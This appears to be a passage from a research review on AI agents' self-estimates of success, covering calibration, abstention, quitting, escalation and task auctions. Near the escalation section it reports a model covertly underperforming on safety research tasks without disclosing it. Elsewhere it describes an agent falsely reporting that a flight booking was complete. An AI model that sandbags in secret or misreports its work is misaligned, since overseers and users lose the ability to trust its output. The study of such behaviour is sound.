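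Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. They didn't ask the working agent for an estimate. Instead, they asked a second copy of the same model, at three points:

- Before the attempt, the copy could read the project's files but couldn't change them or run any code.
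- During the attempt, it read the agent's unfinished work.
- After the attempt, it reviewed the proposed fix. In one version of this review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Stated before | Stated after | Stated after a bug search | AUROC before / after / bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
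| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

The overconfidence is too large to be due to sampling error, but the discrimination figures are much less certain. Before the attempt, the 95% interval for discrimination runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so either model might have been ranking tasks at random. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after an ordinary review, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The direction is surprising because the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer.

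Even if the AUROC of 0.64 is right, it would help an agent only modestly in choosing tasks. Suppose an agent would succeed on 27% of all tasks, and its estimates follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures. If it took only the half it rated itself most likely to succeed on, it would succeed on about 35% of them. With an AUROC of 0.87 it would succeed on about 48%, and with perfect ranking, on 54%.

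Asking several models wouldn't necessarily help either, because the three models made the same mistake on most tasks. All three made the same prediction before the attempt on 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct.

The bug search lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for every model, but cost about twice as much as an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so the search didn't help identify which fixes were wrong. A statistical adjustment of the ordinary estimates gave better calibration. For the other two models, estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. This suggests that they found some real faults, but there were so few tasks that the difference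 could be due to chance. A bug search comes too late to help an agent choose its tasks, although it might catch some false successes.

Estimates fell over the course of an attempt, whereas those of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose. When the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read the work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, its average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below the true success rate. But its estimates fell more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so a falling estimate wasn't a sign that an attempt was failing. The two studies' results may differ because a working agent judges its own progress differently from a copy that reads its unfinished work.

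On research tasks, agents' predictions of their own success improve more clearly by the end. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models searched the web to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at each step. Averaged over models and benchmarks, AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through but reached 0.85 at completion. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first had little to do with the final result. Agents may also find it easier to check an answer against the clues in a question than to predict whether code will pass hidden tests.

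### Underestimates on an easier benchmark

Models are not overconfident in every test. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of software faults. Each model saw the description of the fault and the commands that would test the fix, then stated the probability that it could complete the task correctly in one attempt. The researchers later used these forecasts to simulate auctions.

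The models' success rates ranged only from 75% to 81%, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident by 12 points. The two Claude models were slightly underconfident, Opus 4.5 by 4 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 2. The three GPT models were underconfident by 13 to 17 points. An agent that underestimates itself this much would turn down work it could do, and would succeed more often than it predicted on the tasks it accepted.

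Fradkin and Krishnan scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. They compared each model's score with the score it would have got by stating its own average success rate for every task. Only the two Claude models beat this benchmark, both narrowly, and the other four did worse than it.

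They then gave each model a short "self-history card" before its forecast. The card listed the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average forecast and whether it tended to be over- or underconfident. When there was enough data, the card also included the model's record on the same software project. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and success rate among tasks with similar forecasts, fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points.

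The average Brier score improved from 0.1835 to 0.1693. Most of this improvement probably came from correcting each model's average forecast, because shifting every model's forecasts up or down to match its success rate would have lowered the score by about the same amount (0.014). Even with the card, the forecasts were slightly worse overall than stating the average success rate every time. A record can therefore correct an agent's general optimism or pessimism without helping it much to tell which tasks it will fail. These records also covered every task, whereas an agent that chooses its own tasks has a record only of those it chose.

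### The hard-easy effect

Two of the models were tested in both Kaddour and colleagues' study and Fradkin and Krishnan's, and a third was tested in two variants. This allows a rough comparison of the estimates they made before attempting tasks from the harder benchmark (SWE-bench Pro) and the easier one (SWE-bench Lite).

| Model | Harder: stated / actual | Gap | Easier: stated / actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
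| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% / 27% | +37 points | 77% / 81% | −4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% / 22% | +77 points | 93% / 81% | +12 points |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex variant on the harder set) | 70% / 35% | +35 points | 63% / 81% | −17 points |

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 54 points higher on the easier benchmark, but its average estimate was only about 12 points higher. The other two models gave lower estimates on the easier benchmark than on the harder one. Overconfidence differed between the benchmarks mainly because success rates differed while estimates stayed roughly the same.

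People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They overestimate themselves most on hard tasks and tend to underestimate themselves on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) trace the finding to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff and consider regression to the mean its simplest explanation. In their account, confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy as tasks get harder or easier.

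For example, suppose an agent's average success rate is 60% and it gets only a rough impression of each task. It would then sensibly keep its estimates fairly close to 60%. If it moves them halfway toward 60%, tasks with a true chance of 30% get an average estimate of 45%, and tasks with a true chance of 90% get 75%. The agent looks 15 points overconfident on hard tasks and 15 points underconfident on easy ones.

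The hard-easy effect can reflect the same shrinkage that corrects the winner's curse, so an agent that shows it can still be perfectly calibrated. The effect alone therefore doesn't show that an agent will fail more often than it expects on the tasks it chooses.

The same thing can happen between benchmarks. An agent that doesn't know where a task came from may assume that it is about as hard as ordinary work, but benchmark designers often pick tasks because models fail them. For example, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks, excluded any task on which a leading agent's average score came two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the estimated ceiling. An agent that was well calibrated on ordinary work could look very overconfident on the remaining tasks.

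Regression could explain much of the result for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their estimates on the harder benchmark were below their success rates on the easier one, as we would expect if the estimates reflected only part of the extra difficulty. Regression can't explain Gemini's average estimate of 99%, which is far above its success rate on either benchmark.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If an agent only lacks the average success rate for a new pool of tasks, a record like the self-history card can supply it. If the agent can't tell the tasks apart, the card will make it better calibrated but won't help it choose among them. Either way, an agent that takes work from an unusually hard pool will fail more often than it predicts until someone corrects its estimates.

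The two studies also differ in ways other than difficulty:

- Kaddour and colleagues let a second copy of the model explore the project before estimating. Fradkin and Krishnan asked the model itself and gave it only a written description.
- GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 are different variants and may judge themselves differently.
- Fradkin and Krishnan asked about "one attempt", but took their success rates from runs in which the agent could test and revise its fix. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74% in this setup and 48% in a more limited one. Its average forecast of 63% might have looked overconfident in the limited setup.

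Such details might matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was overconfident on SWE-bench Verified in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, but its predictions were almost exactly right on average in Fradkin and Krishnan's, even though both sets of tasks come from the original SWE-bench.

### Tests that vary difficulty directly

A better test would vary only the difficulty. Michael and colleagues built a question set, LifeEval, to do this. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the person's age at death, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder, and official US life tables give the true probability.

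Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the true probability was under 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92%. The researchers measured difficulty by the best score anyone could achieve, so this overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can't come from labeling a question "hard" because a model happened to get it wrong.

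The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, their overconfidence rose by 1.7 points on average, compared with 7.3 points for the other models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost 10 points, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. But these are single questions, and the range in each one is an obvious clue to how hard it is, whereas coding tasks seldom include such a clue.

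Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, studied a situation closer to agents choosing their own work. They asked three models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. They used the same prompt for an easier benchmark of 100 tasks and a harder one of 89. To measure success rates precisely, they ran each model on each task up to 32 times.

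| Model | Success, easier / harder | Overconfidence, easier / harder |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% / 62% | 13 / 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% / 32% | 22 / 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% / 22% | 38 / 41 points |

All three models were more overconfident on the harder benchmark, but only by 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance with this many tasks. Their estimates fell almost as much as their success rates. Overconfidence varied much more between models than between benchmarks. This suggests that difficulty alone might not produce the large differences in overconfidence between SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Lite, although the gap in difficulty was smaller here.

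A model can recognize that a whole benchmark is harder without being able to judge each task. On one task involving a login system for live connections, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both models may have given high estimates because they recognized a familiar type of task.

The weaker models in this study were also more overconfident. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar pattern with six models answering multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models consistently overestimated themselves, while stronger ones were better calibrated or underconfident. Regression to the mean could contribute here too, because the same questions are harder for a weaker model.

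Models may be best at recognizing extreme difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could identify the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success rates. An agent like this would decline the hardest tasks and choose poorly among the others. Its unpredicted failures would fall largely on tasks of moderate difficulty, as they do in the theory when self-estimates are equally noisy for every task.

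A model can also get a high AUROC by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it is poor at predicting which attempts at the same task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based game. Early in an attempt, the model's confidence separated easier tasks from harder ones well (AUROC 0.83). When it attempted the same task several times, its early confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones much less well (0.61), and a 14B version did no better than chance. Recognizing hard tasks is the more useful skill for choosing tasks, but an agent deciding whether to abandon an attempt also needs to recognize when that attempt is going wrong.

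### Models from the second half of 2026

More recent models are still overconfident. In the most direct test, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own tasks. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then tried to prove or disprove them over about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they already had solutions or had faulty wording.

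The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures (10%), with proofs formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had estimated its chance of success at 62% on average, which implied about 54 solutions.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average estimate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
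| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The estimates still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. This result is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems, several of them with closely related arguments.

The model overestimated its chances by 45 to 57 points in every band except the top one, which contains a single problem. An error of around 50 points makes a 50% threshold nearly useless, because a problem the model has almost no chance of solving can still pass. Selection may have added to the overestimate, but the model didn't attempt any problem it rated below 50%, so the study can't show by how much. The study also has no independent measure of each conjecture's difficulty, so it can't show whether the unpredicted failures fell on the harder ones.

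*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. Before starting each task, the models predicted which of its requirements they would meet and stated their confidence that this prediction would be exactly right. They generally expected near-complete success and were overconfident, but their stated confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones well, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87. A simple statistical adjustment of that confidence improved calibration for all eight models.

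These AUROCs are higher than those on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks also varied more, from waving a hand to completing several chores in order. A model can rank such varied tasks fairly well by number of steps alone. The simulator also introduced random mishaps in about half the runs, such as making the agent drop an object, and no model could have predicted these from the instructions.

Cole and colleagues tested models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on engineering tasks that allow 4 to 18 hours of work. Agents can test their solutions on some cases, but hidden cases determine their score. On average, the models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. They made these forecasts after the work. Because the two figures are close, the models may simply have expected to score as well on the hidden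 cases as on the visible ones.

No published study yet seems to plot late-2026 agents' advance estimates of their own success against an independent measure of difficulty within one set of tasks. Yang and colleagues' benchmark would suit such a study well, because its tasks have four levels of complexity and every model attempted the same 100 tasks.

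## Experiments in which an agent may decline a task or give up

An agent that overestimates its chance of success might still choose tasks well if it declines doubtful ones or becomes more careful after a few failures. Barkan and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which failure cost the model money.

### Nine contracts

Each model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers, one after another, each for a Python problem from BigCodeBench. The model stated its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 if it didn't. Declining cost nothing. All earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the model's context. The instructions warned that some contracts were very hard and told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

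The researchers wanted each model to be able to solve exactly half of the contracts, so they drew problems at random from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the problems that didn't fit those two models. They ran one trial for each of the 512 possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable contracts in a row of nine. Because every arrangement appeared once, a model could not use a run of failures to predict whether the next contract was solvable, and could learn only about itself.

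A model that accepts every contract wins $1 half the time and loses $1 the other half, so on average it earns nothing. A model that declines everything also earns nothing, and so does one that tosses a coin. With perfect self-knowledge, a model would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. In general:

profit per contract offered = $0.50 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

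Some models earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, with the largest gains for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. These models became only slightly better at telling which contracts they would complete successfully. Their profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, as a model with perfect self-knowledge would. Yet its estimates of its chance of success had fallen only somewhat, and it was no better at telling which contracts it would complete. GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate barely changed throughout, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and several smaller models became worse at telling the contracts apart. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%.

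### What caution can and can't do

It may seem odd that a model can earn more without getting better at judging contracts. The reason is that a very lax threshold wastes whatever discrimination the model has. Suppose an agent has an AUROC of 0.70, and its estimates follow bell curves of equal width for solvable and unsolvable contracts. If someone offers it 100 contracts, 50 of them solvable, its results depend on how many it accepts:

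| Accepted | Solvable | Unsolvable | Observed reliability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | $0 |
| 90 | 48 | 42 | 53% | $6 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | 64% | $14 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% | $10 |

Accepting 50 contracts instead of 90 more than doubles the agent's profit. But 18 of the 50 are still bad choices, and the agent now turns down 18 contracts that it could have solved. If it becomes even more cautious, its observed reliability keeps rising while its profit falls. Greater caution lowers coverage, but it removes the bad choices only if the agent can recognize them.

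In this example, the agent's full-set reliability is 50% in every row, so its ability hasn't changed. But the rise from 53% to 64% would look like an improvement in ability to someone reading the agent's record.

The experiment also gave the models one-sided feedback. It showed whether a model had succeeded at a contract it accepted, but after a model declined a contract, it showed only that the model's profit was unchanged. The feedback could therefore reveal overconfidence but not excessive caution. Nine contracts are too few for this to matter much, but an agent that learned this way for months could keep declining work it had become able to do.

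### Rational choices from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether each model's decisions agreed with its own estimates. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit at the time and, within each group, looked for the self-estimate cutoff that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, these cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. So the models behaved much like the simple agent that attempts a task when its self-estimate passes a threshold.

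Most of the models' thresholds were cautious. When gains and losses are equal, a risk-neutral agent accepts any contract it thinks has more than a 50% chance of success. If an agent with no profit so far requires at least 70%, it treats losing $1 as about 2.3 times as bad as gaining $1 is good, because a 30% chance of the loss balances a 70% chance of the gain (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3). Every model was risk-averse by this kind of measure, although most became less so once they had lost more than $2.

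Risk aversion partly makes up for overconfidence, because a higher threshold for accepting contracts offsets inflated estimates. It also explains why acceptance fell so much more than the estimates did. If many of a model's estimates are just above its threshold, a small drop in those estimates leaves many contracts below it.

The paper concludes that the decisions were approximately rational and that the inflated estimates caused the poor results. It bases this partly on utility functions, which describe how much a model values each level of profit. The researchers derived these functions from the cutoffs, and all of them rise with profit, as they should for a rational agent. But this is weak evidence, because their method produces a rising function from any cutoffs between 0% and 100%. The consistency of the cutoffs is better evidence, though it may be partly due to the format, since each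 model gave its estimate and its decision in the same short reply.

The results also have limited relevance to agents at work, because Barkan and colleagues again turned off hidden reasoning, and few real users warn an agent about overconfidence before every job. The researchers used only problems that all the models had solved or all had failed, leaving out those that only some had solved. Because of this selection, nearly every failure fell on a problem that all the models had failed, so the experiment is unsuitable for testing whether unpredicted failures cluster on hard tasks.

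### Questions a model may leave unanswered

Tests of factual knowledge offer a similar choice, and they cover much newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, asks questions about subjects such as law, health and software. A model may answer or admit that it doesn't know. The company publishes three measures:

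- accuracy: correct answers as a share of all questions, including those the model left unanswered
- hallucination rate: wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't get right
- net score: correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions

Accuracy alone rewards guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that wants the highest accuracy should answer everything. Under the net score, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average. More generally, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs k points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above:

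k / (1 + k)

The break-even threshold is zero when wrong answers lose no points, 50% under the net score, and 75% if a wrong answer loses three points. The net score therefore sets the same threshold as the coding contracts. A developer that trains or selects models by accuracy alone in effect sets the threshold at zero, regardless of the model's self-estimates.

Two leading models show how much the choice of measure matters. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The published figures are enough to work out roughly what each did with 100 questions:

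| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Unanswered or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Right, as a share of full answers | 93% | 76% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

(The Gemini column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Claude's accuracy is about 9 points higher on all questions, but Gemini's is 17 points higher on the questions each model chose to answer. Someone who saw only a log of answers would therefore think Gemini far more reliable, even though Claude gave more correct answers.

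Neither comparison shows which model would do better if both had to answer everything. Benchmark accuracy counts an unanswered question as a miss, so it is only a lower limit on full-set reliability. If Gemini were right on about a quarter of the questions it left open, it would match Claude's 68%, though Claude would presumably get some of its own remaining questions right too. Treating partial answers as unanswered, Gemini's full-set reliability could be anywhere from 59% to 95%, and Claude's from 68% to 78%. Gemini's range is wider because it left more questions unanswered, so its better record on the questions it did answer is less informative about the full set.

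The better model for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude, with 68 correct answers, scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini scores 8 points higher if each wrong answer loses a point. The two tie at a penalty of a little over half a point, which is low for most legal or medical questions.

Two older OpenAI models show the same reversal. OpenAI reported that o3 got 59% of questions about people right and 33% wrong, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor, o1. o3 was therefore more accurate over all the questions, but only 64% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 75% for o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones.

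### How attempt rates have changed

In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original version of AA-Omniscience, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led because it had a low hallucination rate, while models from OpenAI and xAI relied more on high accuracy. A year later, the top net score is 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Claude models now lead on accuracy, and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates, including 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

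Claude models have recently been answering more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the original version, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. It got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, it gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones than Claude Fable 5, so its net score didn't change.

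The rise in the hallucination rate makes this look worse than it was. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 20 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then answers 10 of the unanswered questions correctly, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it gives no more wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, more than a third of the increase between the two Claude models came from Fable 5.1 getting more questions right.

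A model may also decline a question that it could answer. Anthropic's safeguards make some Claude models refuse certain scientific questions, which an optional fallback passes to another model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% in Vals AI's test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. That score ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 56% and ranked 94th.

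Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that make up the 38-point difference, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the test, and it was right on at least 89% of the rest. The higher score roughly reflects Fable 5's ability, but a chemist who needs this model's own answers would get results closer to the lower score. The effect was much smaller on Vals AI's overall index, where counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.2 points. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a subject in which an agent declines much of the work.

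### Giving up midway

An agent can also accept a task and then stop before finishing it. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 47 tasks in simulated apps for purposes such as chat, shopping, share trading and flight booking. The agents could choose from more than 300 tools, and some calls failed at random, as they do in real software. A task counted as a success only if the agent made every required change and no unwanted ones. Three people with experience of language-model agents did the same tasks with the same tools.

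| | Success rate | Valid calls per task | Failed calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 18.7 | 6.6 |

GPT-5.1's low score surprised the researchers. They found that it often stopped after a temporary error that it could have overcome, a habit they call "strategic defeatism". In one task, a user asked it to like a friend's latest post. It found the post, but its call to like it returned a network error with a request to try again. GPT-5.1 told the user that it couldn't complete the action. The reference solution speeds up the network with a tool that GPT-5.1 also had, then repeats the call and succeeds.

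Quitting after errors probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.1's failures, though. It averaged 0.3 failed calls per task, so less than a third of its tasks could have included one, yet it failed 81% of all its tasks. Unless the count leaves out network faults, it failed at least half of the tasks without making a failed call. It made about a quarter as many valid calls as people did, which suggests that it often stopped early or skipped necessary steps even when nothing had gone wrong. The result for Llama 3.1 8B shows that persistence isn't enough either.

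Giving up can be less harmful than continuing. GPT-5.1 made fewer unwanted changes than any other model, and in the example it truthfully told the user that it had failed. In another task, a user asked Gemini 3 Flash to sell some shares, find a news article and book the user a flight. It made 69 of the 74 required changes but booked the flight for the wrong person, then reported that it had done everything. A user can repeat a request if the agent says it has given up, but a user who is wrongly told that a flight is booked may not discover the mistake until they reach the airport. ComplexMCP scores both as failures. A log that leaves out abandoned tasks and relies on the agents' own reports would omit GPT-5.1's failure and count Gemini's as a success.

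Premature quitting could also make failures cluster on long tasks even if the agent judges difficulty correctly. Suppose an agent can do every step of every task but quits at the first fault, and each call has a 5% chance of one. It would fail 40% of tasks that take 10 calls and 95% of those that take 60, which is about the length of ComplexMCP's longest tasks. If an analyst measures difficulty by the number of steps, or by how long a person needs, the agent will appear unable to do hard tasks, even though a retest without the faults would show that it can do them.

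These models are at least about a year old, and 47 tasks are too few to compare models with similar scores. But the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash is much too large to be due to chance.

### When to call a person

Instead of abandoning a task, an agent can pass it to a person, which engineers call escalation. This is often the better choice, but deciding when to escalate still depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of success. Suppose a person can complete any of the $1 contracts for a fee of 40 cents. Escalating then earns a certain 60 cents. Attempting the contract earns more on average only if the agent's chance of success is above 80%.

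An agent that estimates its chances accurately would keep the contracts above 80% and escalate the rest. If it overestimates every chance by 20 points, it also keeps contracts with a true chance between 60% and 80%. On a 60% contract, it then earns an average of 20 cents instead of the 60 it would earn by escalating. Its costly mistakes are therefore on contracts of moderate difficulty, because it still escalates the hardest ones. An underconfident agent pays for help with work it could have done. Its observed reliability would be excellent, which is one reason to report the escalation rate next to the success rate.

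Experiments on confidence estimates made during a task give little evidence that it is safer for an agent to start work and escalate when its confidence falls, even though it has more information by then. In Kaddour and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.5, a rule based on the size of the fall would have interrupted the wrong attempts. Concrete signs of trouble, such as a test that keeps failing, may be a better trigger than a drop in stated confidence.

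All of this assumes that an agent does as well as it can on the tasks it keeps. But OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

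## Tests of bidding and routing by confidence

When several agents can do the same job, a system can have each one estimate its chance of success and give the task to the agent with the highest estimate. Overconfident agents then get tasks that others would have done better, and underconfident agents get little work. The system can avoid this by using a router to predict which agent will do best, but it then loses any information in the agents' self-estimates.

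### The case for bidding

Fradkin and Krishnan use a model of two agents to argue for bidding. Suppose a completed task is worth $10. The strong agent costs $2 per attempt and can do 80% of tasks, while the weak one costs $0.50 and can do 50%. Whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Average cost | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
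| Always use the cheap agent | 50% | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Always use the strong agent | 80% | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Run both at once | 90% | $2.50 | $6.50 |
| Try the cheap agent, then the strong one if it fails | 90% | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Let the agents bid, if they know which tasks they can do | 90% | $1.05 | $7.95 |

Each agent bids its cost if it can do the task and doesn't bid if it can't. The cheap agent wins every task it can do, the strong agent wins the others it can do, and nobody pays for an attempt at the 10% that neither can do. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that such a market never does worse than always using one agent or always running both. They don't compare it with trying the cheap agent first and using the strong one only if it fails, which does nearly as well in this example. But that policy takes longer and needs a reliable way to check the cheap agent's work.

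The advantage of bidding depends on how well the agents judge their own abilities. If the cheap agent judged itself able to do every task, it would win them all and the average gain would fall to $4.50, the lowest in the table. The agents' judgment doesn't have to be perfect, though, because a bid is useful if it gives the buyer new information about the specific task.

Agents can have such information even though there are few leading models and a buyer can test them all. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a blog post by Fradkin and Krishnan, gives the example of a question in a chat that began three weeks ago. The chat has since split into several branches, and software has repeatedly compressed its history to save space. A router would have to process all of this to decide which agent should take the next step, whereas an agent already working on the project has much of it.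 Besides its model, an agent also has tools, files and instructions from its operator, which the buyer may not be able to see.

These are good reasons to expect agents' self-estimates to be useful on long projects. But experiments on bidding have mostly used self-contained tasks, where bidding has the least advantage because a router can use the same task description as the agents.

### An auction with one bidder

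Fradkin and Krishnan used the forecasts they had collected on 93 software tasks to simulate an auction. It worked as follows:

1. The model stated its chance of success, p, and how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it expected to use. The researchers converted the tokens into dollars.
2. They calculated the lowest payment at which the model would expect to break even, assuming that it earns the payment only if it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. This was its bid.
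3. They drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1.
4. If the bid was below the reserve price, the model won the task. It then earned the reserve price, rather than its own bid, if it succeeded.

The formula for the bid is:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

The researchers repeated the draw 100 times for each task. Because the bid doesn't affect the payment, a model does best on average if it bids according to its true chance of success. Bidding lower would only win it jobs that pay too little to cover the risk, and bidding higher would only lose it profitable ones.

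If we ignore the token cost, a model whose stated chance of success is two-thirds or less has to bid at least $1, so it never wins. The next table shows the results for three models that all succeed on 80.6% of tasks but have different stated chances of success.

| Stated chance | Bid | Auctions won | Profit it expects per task offered | Actual profit per task offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | $0.15 | 85% | $0.34 | $0.06 |
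| 80.6% | $0.48 | 52% | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 63% | $1.17 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

This explains why Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of its auctions in the simulation and GPT-5.2 won only 5.4%, although both had a success rate of 80.6%. Gemini's self-estimates averaged 93%, and GPT-5.2's averaged 63%. GPT-5.2 presumably won its few auctions on tasks it rated well above its average.

In each auction, one model bid against a random price. Gemini won so often because it was so confident, and its wins took no work away from GPT-5.2. With no rivals to outbid, there could also be no winner's curse of the kind that comes from outbidding them.

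Fradkin and Krishnan report that Gemini also made the most money, at $0.303 profit per task, though its own forecasts implied $0.353. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with $0.080. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006, but could have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could do. On these figures, the auction didn't penalize overconfidence. The tasks were fairly easy, so a model that took nearly all of them still completed most, while an underconfident model missed out on nearly all the profit.

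However, Gemini's reported profit is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty. A model that always bids $0.15 and succeeds 80.6% of the time would collect about $0.39 per task offered and pay about $0.33 in penalties, leaving a profit of $0.06. To earn the reported $0.30, Gemini would have had to lose most of the auctions for tasks it was going to fail, and its forecasts were much too poor for that. A penalty of about $0.50 would fit the reported profit better. With a $2 penalty, a model as overconfident as Gemini would earn about 40% less than one that knew its average success rate. Whether such an auction rewards overconfidence therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

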